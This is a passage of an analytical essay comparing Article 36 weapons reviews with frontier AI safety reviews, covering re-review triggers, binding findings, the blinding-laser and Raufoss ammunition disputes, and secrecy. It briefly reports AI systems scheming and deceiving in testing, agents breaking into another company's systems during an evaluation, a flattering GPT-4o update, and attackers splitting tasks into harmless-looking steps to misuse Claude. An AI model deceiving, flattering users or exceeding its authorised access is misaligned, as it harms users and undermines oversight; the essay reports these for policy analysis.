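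Weapons that keep learning in use are harder to review in large numbers. If an army fields 200 drones and each learns from its own missions, after a month it has 200 slightly different weapons, some of them at the front, where no test team can reach them. The army could avoid most of these problems by collecting data in the field, retraining one model at home and sending the same tested update to every drone. But it would adapt to the enemy somewhat more slowly, and fast adaptation is the main attraction of learning in the field.

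### What makes a developer test a model again

AI developers must also decide when a changed model needs a new review, and some have set numerical thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It also required an assessment once six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies seem to have chosen their numbers largely by judgement.

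The six-month rule addressed small updates that accumulate, a problem that the test of material change does not resolve. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that contained this rule.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead bases reviews on events. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. The European code of practice, published in July 2025, is the most detailed. The table compares these triggers with those for weapons.

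| Trigger | Weapons reviews | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater capability | Britain: any change in capability | OpenAI: unexpectedly large gains from an update |
| More computing power | None | Anthropic's version 2.2: fourfold increase in effective compute |
| Elapsed time | Netherlands: a date set in the approval | EU code: every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
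| New tools, access or uses | Switzerland: a modification that alters intended use | OpenAI: significant changes in deployment; EU code: additional tools |
| New evidence | Belgium: any relevant new information | EU code: serious incidents |

The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Without training a model any further, a company can connect it to a web browser and let it run commands on a computer. The model can then do things that its earlier tests did not cover, much like Buchan's defensive software after it gained the ability to strike back. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can also take a tiny fraction of the computing power used to build it.

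A model that costs less to run is the AI counterpart of the lighter drone. Halving the cost and changing nothing else could help an attacker, though by Buchan's reasoning it looks like a routine gain in efficiency. AISI found that models got further in a simulated network attack when they had more tokens to work with. At half the price, an attacker with a fixed budget can buy 200 million tokens instead of 100 million. Whether the saving is material depends on how close the model was to completing the attack.

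The EU code handles such cases better than a list of technical changes could. A company that signs the code must update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed version on the market. This still takes judgement, but the company is judging whether its argument for safety holds. A weapons reviewer could do the same by writing down the assumptions behind an approval, for example that the drone will stay over open country, and reopening the review when one of them fails.

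California's Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The developer defines which modifications are substantial, explains its definition in its own framework, and applies it to its own models. A defence ministry also decides for itself what counts as a "new" weapon, but its duty to review comes from a treaty, and other parties to the treaty may interpret that duty more strictly.

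### Reviewing at the pace of releases

Recent releases have left outside reviewers little time. Jones reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1, and the company announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. METR's eleven-week study of one kind of risk at Anthropic had ended eleven days before that announcement.

If the six companies that accepted the December deadlines under the White House accord each released a major model every ten weeks, evaluators would have about 30 to review a year, not counting smaller updates, new tools or cheaper versions. An institute that examined each major model as thoroughly as METR examined Anthropic would need several teams working constantly.

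Reviews could vary in depth. Buchan suggests this for weapons, where a thorough early review can make a later one short. The EU code similarly provides for lighter tests, which companies can largely automate, at set points during development. A later review can be short only if the earlier one is still relevant. A model that shares most of its training with its predecessor may need only a short check, but the evaluator needs evidence of that similarity from the developer.

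### Use and testing before release

A review held just before release, like a weapons review held just before fielding, comes when acting on an objection is expensive. By then the AI developer has paid for training, has often announced a release date, and knows that a competitor may release first.

A review at release also comes too late for some dangers. Companies use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them, and thieves can steal an unreleased model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. A review at release can also be too early, because companies and users keep adding tools and finding new uses for a model afterwards. Release matters most when a developer lets people download a model's weights, since it cannot take them back. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still restrict or withdraw it.

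The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers argue this exemption covers tests like OpenAI's.

The text of the Act offers some support to both sides. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and a test that reaches another company's computers has plainly had effects in the real world. However, the Act defines that phrase as a trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that its designers meant to keep isolated does not fit that definition well. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, so it offers less protection to a company testing a model it already sells.

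Internal use raises a similar problem. According to a recital in the Act, a model that a company uses for purely internal processes does not count as on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose model writes most of the code for its commercial products would struggle to meet those conditions. A developer that uses a model only to run experiments might meet them, even if the experiments are dangerous.

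Unlike the AI Act, Article 36 explicitly covers study and development, so a ministry cannot postpone its first review by calling a project research. This is partly because the AI Act regulates a market and tries not to burden science, while Article 36 binds governments that are preparing to use force.

Copying Article 36 would close only part of the European gap. A review during development covers whether using the finished weapon would be lawful, while domestic safety rules cover whether trials are safe for people who live near the test range. An Article 36 review of an experimental AI agent would examine its planned use and could overlook poor isolation during testing. A developer needs a separate check, run by someone with the authority to refuse, before it gives an unreleased model access to real networks.

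California's Senate Bill 53 comes closest to covering the period when a model is used internally before its public release. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to send the state summaries of any such assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Major releases are about ten weeks apart, so a developer could use a model internally and release it before the next summary is due.

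## What reviews have stopped or changed

An early review does little good if the armed forces can ignore its result. Article 36 does not specify how binding a finding is within the government. The table shows how eight countries treat a finding, based on the 2017 survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen and, for Australia and the United States, on Daoust and colleagues (2002).

| Country | Force of a finding | Room to change or avoid it |
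|---|---|---|
| Australia | Not legally binding, but a negative finding prevents a purchase | Officials can seek further advice |
| Belgium | Advisory, usually followed | The chief of defence need not follow it |
| Germany | Binding unless overruled | A decision to overrule it |
| Netherlands | Binding on the armed forces once the minister decides | No formal appeal, but the commission can reconsider on request |
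| New Zealand | Binding | No appeal |
| Norway | Advisory, with significant weight | The government, the minister or the chief of defence can set it aside |
| Sweden | Not legally binding | The authority that asked for the review can appeal to the government |
| United States | No purchase without a satisfactory review | A programme manager can ask for a new review on new information |

Whether a finding is binding matters less than one might expect. In Australia, a negative finding stops the purchase even though it isn't binding, while few of Germany's binding findings settle the decision to buy.

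American reviewers have considerable formal power. Their findings can delay a purchase when information is missing, or lead the armed forces to remove weapons already in stock. But the reviewing lawyer usually cannot attach conditions to an approval. Other officials write the rules of engagement and operating procedures, often with advice from other lawyers, so a reviewer can block a weapon more easily than restrict its use.

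### Conditions and withdrawn requests

Dutch reviews can end in approval, approval with conditions, or rejection. By 2017 the Dutch commission had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the chief of defence, which bind all the armed forces. Dutch reviews have therefore mostly changed how soldiers may use a weapon. The Belgian commission did something similar when it recommended safe distances for non-lethal projectiles.

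It is harder to find out how many weapons the Dutch have rejected. When a request is likely to fail, the reviewers tell the armed service early, and the service can withdraw the request or propose a different weapon. If a weapon doesn't meet the legal requirements, Sweden's delegation encourages the authority concerned to change its design or limit its use. If the authority does so, the weapon may be recorded as approved.

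A count of rejections can be misleading because it leaves out weapons withdrawn before a formal decision. Suppose two ministries each consider 100 weapons. In the first, the lawyers object to ten, and the armed forces withdraw nine of these after an informal warning. That leaves one rejection in 91 completed reviews, a rate of 1.1 per cent. In the second, the lawyers object to only one weapon and formally reject it, a rate of 1 per cent. The first ministry's lawyers stopped ten times as many weapons, but an outsider who sees only the formal decisions can't know that.

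The lack of known refusals therefore doesn't settle whether reviews work. Two disputes over particular weapons are more informative because people outside the reviewing government challenged its reasoning.

### The American opinion on blinding lasers

On 29 September 1988 Hugh Overholt, the US Army's Judge Advocate General, signed an opinion that using lasers against people was lawful, even to blind them permanently. W. Hays Parks, who led the international law team in Overholt's office, prepared the opinion, and the Navy's and Air Force's international lawyers agreed with it. The ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988) reproduces the text. The opinion answered in advance the main legal question that a review of any blinding laser would raise, though it did not review a particular weapon.

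No specific rule banned lasers, so the question was whether blinding a soldier caused unnecessary suffering. Parks considered laser injuries more humane than other wounds of modern war, because bullets, mines and shell fragments also blind soldiers and often kill them. American disability tables treated blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities. He also saw a contradiction in banning such lasers, because under a ban a crew aiming a laser at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but could not use the laser against a soldier walking ten metres away.

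The tank argument is weak because the law often treats intended and incidental harm differently. For example, it tolerates some incidental harm to civilians but never allows an attacker to aim at them. The comparison with other wounds is stronger, but it depends on which outcome is compared with blindness. Death is not the only alternative, since most wounded soldiers survive and many recover.

The opinion also treated the failure of earlier Swedish and Swiss proposals for a ban as a sign that governments accepted blinding lasers as lawful. Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked on the issue for the ICRC, offers a simpler explanation in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalling that most governments knew nothing about these lasers and thought they were science fiction.

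Even so, the American reading was defensible in 1988. Participants at four ICRC expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding by laser, though the vast majority wanted a specific rule.

In January 1995, at the last meeting before treaty negotiations began, the American delegation was the only one to oppose any new ban on blinding lasers. The Army was then preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the weapon could burn a retina from about 900 metres. On 31 August the Army awarded a contract for 50 prototypes, the first step in a $275 million programme to buy about 2,500. The next day the defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and announced support for negotiations on a ban.

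The treaty conference in Vienna adopted the ban on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force in July 1998. The Army had by then cancelled the rifle laser. Bellamy's *US cancels laser weapon that can cause blindness* reports that the United States accepted the laser was dangerous to the eye, although its main targets were optical instruments and other sensors.

Doswald-Beck attributes the reversal to pressure from outside the Pentagon, including the ICRC's campaign, an earlier report by Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress. Legal review had not prompted it. Army lawyers had defended the rifle laser again in 1994, arguing that even a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect it, because its main purpose was to disrupt optical equipment. Human Rights Watch replied that the laser would not destroy a pair of binoculars, but that the lenses would focus the beam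 into the user's eye.

The final treaty took the phrase "specifically designed" from Perry's statement and allowed for incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment, so the Army's lawyers might still have been able to defend the weapon it gave up. Human Rights Watch (1998) later reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding laser programmes but seemed to be modifying others as dazzlers, which are meant to impair sight temporarily.

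The 1988 opinion may have been right despite the later treaty, since states can ban a weapon that was previously lawful. But the opinion did not protect the government from a costly mistake. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield lasers by 1995 without fully fielding one. The ICRC (2026) counts the ban among the most effective disarmament measures because it came before armies widely used the weapon. Article 36 is meant to work at the same early stage, but in this case the lawyers accepted the weapon, and a public campaign and a treaty later stopped it.

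### The dispute over 12.7 mm ammunition

The second dispute concerned a 12.7 mm multipurpose bullet developed at Raufoss in Norway in the 1970s. It contains explosive and incendiary charges that go off after it strikes a hard surface, such as the skin of an aircraft. It weighs about 43 grams, far below the 400-gram minimum that the St Petersburg Declaration sets for such projectiles. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, says these rounds violate the Declaration as written, although they are now common.

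Before production, staff at the manufacturer's factory also discussed the round's legality, according to a master's thesis on its history (Konow, 2023). They concluded that it was lawful because armies would use it against equipment. Soldiers later reportedly fired it at people.

In 1998 the ICRC told American officials that the round had exploded in tests on blocks of soap, used in place of human tissue. Parks, who had the task of answering, writes in *Small Arms Review* that he reviewed the ammunition for the United States in 1998 and 2000, found it lawful both times, and led the American delegation that challenged the ICRC. The governments represented at the expert meeting in March 1999 were those of Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States, the four countries that manufactured the round.

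Parks objected that the testers had fired from 100 metres, although the round was mainly meant for use against equipment 500 to 1,500 metres away. They had also used soap denser than human tissue, in three blocks that together were about as thick as five men standing in a row. The experts demanded new tests, which took place in Switzerland in September 1999. Parks reports that no round exploded in shots simulating a range of 500 metres.

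The official Swiss report was less definite. According to Parks, it found possible late ignition of the explosive in six of 18 shots and early ignition in two fired at full speed. If all eight shots were among the 18, that is 44 per cent, not far from the 50 per cent the ICRC claimed across both sets of tests. In 2004 a Norwegian defence researcher attributed the traces to a small incendiary charge in the nose and concluded that the main explosive had not ignited in the blocks.

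The two sides also disagreed about the law. The experts from the producing countries thought a bullet would be illegal if its designers meant it to detonate on hitting the human body. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*, state that customary law bans the use against people of bullets that explode inside the body. Henckaerts (2007), in *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, explains that the ICRC study avoided the word "designed" because it would require proof of the designer's intent. He considers it enough that the explosion is foreseeable in normal use. He also denies that the 1998 test was flawed, and says the Swiss range conducted both tests under accepted protocols.

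The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as normal use. Parks dismisses the tests at 100 metres because the round is mainly meant for hitting distant equipment, but he weakens his case by also writing that neither law nor American doctrine prohibits soldiers from deliberately firing it at people. If soldiers may do that, a reviewer needs to know what the round does at every distance from which they are likely to shoot someone.

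Other evidence supports Parks. Australia and Belgium reached the same legal conclusion, and Australia was not one of the four producers. When a Norwegian official told a conference in 2001 that the round complied with international law, no government disagreed. Norway's parliament later voted down a proposed ban on exporting it.

In both cases, Parks could reach the result his government wanted without misstating the law. Much depended on which injuries he compared with blindness in the laser opinion, and on the firing distance in the ammunition dispute. AI developers make similar choices when they test whether a model helps someone make a weapon. A model may help a trained biologist only a little but a novice a great deal, so the choice of test subjects can decide the result. Parks's two cases are not evidence of how often weapons reviewers favour their own side, since they are well known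 because outsiders objected.

### When developers hold back a model

AI developers have also delayed, restricted and changed models because of their own reviews. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In July 2025 it postponed releasing a model whose weights it planned to publish, because it wanted more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were public. It released the model in August, after tests in which its staff tried to train it to cause harm.

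Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4 during its review. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much scheming and deception in an early version that it advised Anthropic not to use or release that version. Anthropic trained the model further, judged that it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version in May 2025. It also added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give novices significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sweden similarly prefers to change a weapon's design or limit its use. But Apollo's advice was not binding, and Anthropic itself decided whether its changes were enough.

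Anthropic has restricted who can use its Mythos models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. By November it was offering one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is generally available, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. This arrangement relies on Fable's safeguards, because anyone who gets around them, as another company did with Fable 5 earlier in the year, gains some of the abilities Anthropic meant to restrict.

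OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Other tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like it. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and admitted that launching it had been the wrong decision. The testers' opinion was advisory, like a Belgian finding, but OpenAI had not followed it. The company then promised to treat behaviour problems like these as a reason to block a release.

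The public record of AI reviews is also selective, but in a different way. A defence ministry gains little by announcing that it nearly bought an illegal weapon, whereas a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's capabilities. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2. Companies have much less reason to publicise warnings that their managers overruled, so the known cases probably make developers look more cautious than they are.

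### Orders to soldiers and terms for customers

A weapons manufacturer, like an AI developer, cannot give its customers orders. The makers of the Raufoss round meant it to be used against equipment, but the armies that bought it did not have to use it that way. By 2006, more than two dozen countries had it in stock. An AI developer that publishes its model's weights is in much the same position, since it cannot see what people do with their copies.

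A developer that runs the model on its own computers has more control, because it can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and told the model that it was testing a company's defences. Anthropic detected the campaign and closed the accounts, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets.

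Military discipline, like banning a customer, often comes after the harm. But a banned customer, unlike a soldier, may be able to open another account under a false name. Limiting a model to approved organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos, narrows this difference. The company knows who its customers are, can write conditions into their contracts and can end access for any customer that breaks them.

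Such contracts work less well when the customer has more power than the developer. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse two uses of its models but could not make the Pentagon accept those limits.

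## What is kept secret and what is published

Article 36 does not require a state to publish its weapons reviews. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (McClelland, 2003) quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary, under which a state need not announce its findings even if it finds its own new weapon illegal.

A government can still choose to disclose that a review took place, how its reviewers work, or what they concluded about a particular weapon. Over the past decade or so, several governments have become more open about how their reviewers work, but they have disclosed much less about individual reviews.

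### Whether a review took place

Nick Harvey, Britain's armed forces minister from 2010 to 2012, told members of parliament that a review had found depleted uranium weapons permissible under the Geneva Conventions, but no such review had taken place. Harvey apologised, said he had made the mistake in good faith, and ordered civil servants to carry out a review, according to a Guardian article quoted by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision.

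Article 36's *Call for increased transparency in UK weapons reviews* explains that campaigners and parliamentarians then wrote to Harvey because they wanted the coming review of CHARM3, a tank round containing depleted uranium, to be transparent. Battle Updates reproduces a written question from May 2012 in which Katy Clark, a member of parliament, asked when the review would be complete.

Britain's formal system for reviewing weapons dated from 1998, yet the responsible minister did not know whether it had examined depleted uranium ammunition. Critics followed depleted uranium closely, and a missing review of a less controversial weapon might never have come to light.

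Some states keep records that would reveal a missing review, at least to officials. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that when Norway's armed forces ask the ministry to approve a weapons project, they must document that its legality has been assessed. Swedish agencies must report every weapons project to the review delegation, which reports on its work to the government once a year. New Zealand had begun to keep an internal record of its reviews only within the previous decade, so its officials may not have been able to tell which older weapons had been reviewed.

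### Who can read a finding

Belgium does not classify its reviews, but only people who need the information for their work can read them. The Netherlands applies the same rule to government employees, because the opinions can contain military details and manufacturers' commercial information. German officials decide on access case by case under national law.

Anyone can ask for the Swedish delegation's record of decisions and any of its unclassified documents. In New Zealand, people can request copies of reviews under the Official Information Act 1982. Requests in either country may not get a useful answer, because governments are most likely to withhold the technical evidence behind a finding.

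The United States classifies its reviews, but Pentagon lawyers often share them with colleagues in other services, so an Air Force lawyer reviewing a weapon can learn from an Army opinion on a similar one. When the United States exports a weapon, it can also give the buyer some information from the review. The seller decides how much to share, and a buyer that has to reach its own legal view has good reason to read that information critically.

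The reasoning behind a review occasionally becomes public. The American opinion on blinding lasers is available in full, and Parks defended his reviews of the Raufoss ammunition in print. Outsiders can therefore question particular steps in his argument, such as his comparison of blindness with other wounds or his view of the right test distance, which they couldn't do with a one-line announcement that a weapon is lawful.

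### Why governments keep reviews secret

McClelland, who reviewed land equipment for the British armed forces, argues for secrecy mainly on military grounds. New weapons reveal what a state's forces will be able to do in future. On the battlefield, an enemy who knows how a weapon performs also knows its range and what the commander using it cannot do.

The conditions a reviewer attaches to an approval can be especially sensitive. Buchan's reviewer would approve the armed vehicle only for slow travel over stable ground in good weather. An enemy who read those conditions would know to attack in bad weather. But an outside lawyer would most want to see them too, because they show whether the reviewer took the test results seriously.

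Dutch and American reviews also contain confidential commercial information from the companies that make the weapons. A company that expected its rivals to read its test data might give the reviewers less of it.

Governments also withhold legal advice because lawyers may write more frankly if they do not expect publication. Britain's freedom of information law exempts privileged legal advice unless the public interest in releasing it is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding it. Publication might also discourage members of the Belgian commission from recording their disagreements. This is a weaker reason for withholding the conclusion, because a ministry could announce that it had approved a weapon without releasing the lawyers' advice.

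McClelland sees little value in publishing an edited review, because readers could not judge its rigor without the information that security officials had removed. I agree that an edited version could not serve as a full audit, but it could answer simpler questions. British reviewers list the documents they relied on in footnotes, including trial results and computer models. If the ministry published the types of document without their contents, readers would learn whether anyone had fired the weapon or only simulated it, but not whether the results justified approval.

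### What secrecy costs

Buchan accepts that states have legitimate security concerns, but he thinks secrecy makes reviews uneven and leads people to doubt that states conduct them properly, or at all. One ministry might examine a drone for a year while another spends a week on the same model, and outsiders would see no difference.

Secrecy also prevents reviewers from building a shared body of precedent. Some allies exchange information, and Britain keeps in touch with its allies' weapons lawyers, partly through posts in their armed forces. But there is no public collection of reviews where a Belgian lawyer could look up how other countries dealt with a weapon that learns in the field. Each country may have to solve the same problem alone, and two countries bound by the same treaty may reach different answers without knowing it.

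In April 2016 the group Article 36 made a broader critique in a briefing for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It said that a state that reviewed such a weapon would not have to tell anyone, and that other governments and organisations would have no formal way to object. The group feared that states would interpret the law narrowly and that each approval would make the next one easier. It also found no evidence that states were following the ICRC's advice to consider telling others when a weapon fails a review.

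The group is a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and was arguing for an international ban, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of national reviews. But governments do not dispute the secrecy. A month earlier, the UK Ministry of Defence had acknowledged that little information was public about how states buy and review weapons, and warned that national security would always limit openness.

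In *'Virtually no public scrutiny'* (2015), published by the group Article 36, Thomas Nash, who worked for the group, said the public could scrutinise the development of medicines and consumer goods far more closely than that of weapons. The comparison is fair, although published test data could help an enemy defeat a weapon, a risk that doesn't apply to medicines. Nash also suggested that anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions might never have come into use if states that took humanitarian concerns seriously had reviewed them. That is hard to test, because armies were already using both in the Second World War, decades before Article 36 of Additional Protocol I required such reviews.

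Secrecy also raises Kotlik's question of whether anyone can verify that states comply with Article 36. Goussac and Liivoja point out that military AI has no international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. An inspector can visit a chemical plant and take samples, but to check a weapons review, an inspector would have to read the file, understand the weapon and work through the legal reasoning. States refuse to share the information this requires. Outsiders can confirm that a state has a review procedure, and sometimes that it reviewed a particular weapon, but they can rarely tell whether the review was done well.

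### Sharing the method without the results

Goussac and Liivoja argue that states can build confidence by explaining how and when they conduct reviews and which standards they apply, while keeping the results and technical details secret.

States were slow to do even this. During the United Nations talks, the disarmament group Mines Action Canada complained that few governments had been willing to discuss their review process at an expert meeting the year before. In autumn 2015 Britain held what it called the first international Weapons Review Forum. Fourteen states discussed reviews among themselves and in open sessions with academics, procurement staff and arms industry representatives.

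SIPRI's 2017 compendium, by Boulanin and Verbruggen, collected answers from nine governments. It was meant to let states show their commitment to the law, provide facts for a discussion of best practice, and offer examples to countries setting up their own systems. Boulanin told SIPRI that more openness about procedures could become a "virtuous circle", since it would let states prove their commitment and help others improve. But the compendium relies on what ministries wrote about themselves, and it gives much less information about how closely reviewers follow the rules than about the rules themselves, which it describes in detail.

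Australia published its own guide in April 2024, so outsiders can read what it expects of its reviewers. It has also convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons:

- The first took place in Sydney in March 2023.
- The second, also in Sydney, was in April 2024. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that it brought together experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Government experts described their national practice on the first day. Later discussions covered the role of industry, the security of autonomous weapons and how much information states should share.
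- The third was in Geneva in March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), which summarises the national presentations, government experts explained how their countries review autonomous and AI-enabled systems. They took part voluntarily, and the stated aim was to improve state practice.

Six of the eight countries represented in 2024 had already answered SIPRI's questionnaire. China, Russia and Israel neither attended nor answered it. Wolf and colleagues describe a community of "like-minded" states. These meetings probably help reviewers do their jobs better, but can do little to reassure states about rivals that do not attend.

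*Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development*, by HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, describes another kind of expert exchange, which the ICRC held in Kyiv in April 2026. Lawyers, soldiers and technical experts discussed how to review weapons that many groups develop and keep updating. Outsiders may not learn much about such weapons from a description of the official procedure, because changes can happen far from the ministry that wrote it.

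Publishing the procedure would not have exposed Harvey's mistake either, because even a perfect description of the British system would not have shown Parliament that the depleted uranium round had never gone through it.

### What AI developers disclose

AI developers publish far more about individual reviews than defence ministries do. System cards sometimes include findings that embarrass the developer. The card for Claude Opus 4 is about 120 pages long and includes Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version. No defence ministry is known to have published comparable advice against one of its weapons while bringing a later version into service.

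The developer chooses most of what appears in a system card. It selects the tests, decides how much detail to give, and may decide that a release does not need a card. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying publicly that it was not a frontier model. British weapons lawyers make a similar decision when they find that a new radio needs no review, but they record their reasons in a government file.

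Laws and codes now require some disclosures, but not all of these are public:

| Document | Who receives it | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | Whatever the developer leaves out, unless a law requires it |
| Anthropic's risk report | Anyone, with a fuller version for some outside reviewers | Passages that Anthropic redacts |
| Model report under the EU code of practice | The EU AI Office | Most of the report; the developer publishes a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
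| Release report under California's Senate Bill 53 | Anyone | Trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety |
| Summary of internal-use risks under Senate Bill 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The summary itself, which is exempt from public records requests |

Under the EU code, a developer explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and includes any available reports from external evaluators. The public may see little of this, but the AI Office can use the Commission's legal powers to demand more information. Defence ministries don't have to submit their weapons reviews to any comparable outside body.

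California also requires a developer that redacts a document it must publish to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without causing the harm the redaction is meant to prevent. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, and an investigator may be able to check later whether the developer had a good reason to remove it. Article 36 contains no such rule, and a defence ministry that keeps a whole review secret need not acknowledge that the review exists.

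### METR's redacted evidence

METR, an outside reviewer, saw more evidence than it could publish in its November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

This resembles McClelland's argument about military advantage, and it has some merit. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But the same information would help Anthropic's competitors, so the company also had a commercial reason to remove it. Readers cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

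Readers can still check part of METR's argument, such as the finding that the estimated speed-up on benchmarks shrinks when METR includes models from all developers. But they cannot reproduce how METR got from the private evidence to its overall estimate.

METR did at least tell readers that the missing evidence was important. They might otherwise have assumed that Anthropic had removed only minor details. Readers know that METR had stronger grounds for its estimate than the published ones, and they can decide how far to trust METR about the evidence that was withheld. METR refused payment and publicly criticized Anthropic's August risk report, and both are reasons to trust it.

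### Letting an outsider see the full file

One option between full secrecy and full publication is to let an outside body read the complete file while the public sees only the method and the conclusion. METR's work at Anthropic came close to this, although METR had access for only one kind of risk.

The idea is older in weapons law, but states have hardly tried it. McClelland mentions a December 2000 Danish Red Cross report that discussed an international clearing house and a depository for reviews. He rejected international monitoring because he thought states would never hand over the necessary secrets. The same objection applies to a more recent proposal by Nayak and colleagues to deposit reviews of autonomous cyber weapons with the ICRC.

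Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, working with the group Article 36, studied how Britain and the European Union regulate less-lethal police weapons, nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. According to the group's 2016 briefing, the initial findings suggested that states consider publishing certain results or procedures, involve independent bodies in enforcing compliance, and make clear which politicians are accountable for the outcome.

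A national body would avoid much of McClelland's objection because the secrets would stay within the state. Sweden's independent delegation is the closest example, but it conducts the reviews itself rather than checking someone else's.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee offers a model from another field. Its members, drawn from both houses of parliament, examine secret material about the intelligence agencies and publish reports with sensitive passages removed. No state is known to have a similar committee that reads individual weapons reviews. Such a committee would need technical advice to judge whether a review was rigorous, but it could have discovered without that advice that the depleted uranium review did not exist.

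METR and the EU AI Office, the two outside checks on frontier AI, have opposite weaknesses. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it can examine the company's evidence only while Anthropic allows it. The EU AI Office has legal powers and does not depend on a company's goodwill, but the reports it receives are confidential, so the public cannot easily tell how thoroughly it examines them.

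## How few states hold reviews and why

Secrecy also makes it hard to say how many states review their weapons. Observers can count only the states whose reviews they have heard about, and no count has found more than about 20, although more than 170 states have a duty to hold reviews.

### What the counts show

By 2005, observers had identified formal, full-time review programmes in nine of the 166 states that had joined Additional Protocol I. In September 2016, when the Protocol had 174 parties, Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told a round table in Sanremo that 15 to 20 states were known to conduct their own reviews. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported fewer than 20. No newer count seems to exist, and Buchan still relied on the 2019 figure in 2026.

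| Year | States known to conduct reviews | Parties to the Protocol | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9 | 166 | 5% |
| 2016 | 15 to 20 | 174 | 9 to 11% |
| 2019 | Fewer than 20 | 174 | At most 11% |

The apparent rise after 2005 may not be real. The first count covered only formal, full-time programmes, so it would have missed a state whose ministry just asks a lawyer to look at each weapon it buys. The later counts included any state known to conduct its own reviews. Giacca named only six of his 15 to 20 states and The Strategist gave no full list, so nobody can check whether the same states appear in both counts.

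The shares in the table are also slightly too high, because one of Giacca's six examples was the United States, which has not joined the Protocol. If his total included Israel, another non-party, he counted only 13 to 18 parties, or 7 to 10 per cent of all parties.

The true figure could be higher, since some states may review weapons without disclosing it. But for even half of the 174 parties to be complying, about 70 would have to be conducting reviews that no observer has heard of. A few parties, such as Costa Rica, have no army and may rarely have anything to review, but most of the others buy weapons at least occasionally.

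Another weakness of counting states is that it gives Belgium and the United States equal weight. Several of the known reviewers are among the world's largest arms producers, so probably well over 10 per cent of new weapons go through a review. But a state that holds reviews can still miss a weapon, as Britain did with its depleted uranium round.

### Why so few

A state that ignores Article 36 faces no obvious consequence. It does not have to report its reviews to anyone, no inspectors visit, and the article sets no penalty. The closest thing to a reporting duty is Article 84 of the Protocol, which, according to the ICRC, allows parties to ask one another about their review procedures. A government without a procedure might find the question embarrassing, but it could still buy weapons.

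The Strategist emphasises cost. A reviewer needs a technical description of the weapon, data on its performance and evidence of its effects on health and the environment. This information costs more to collect as weapons become more complex. A small country that buys one type of drone may have nobody who can judge how the drone's software recognises targets.

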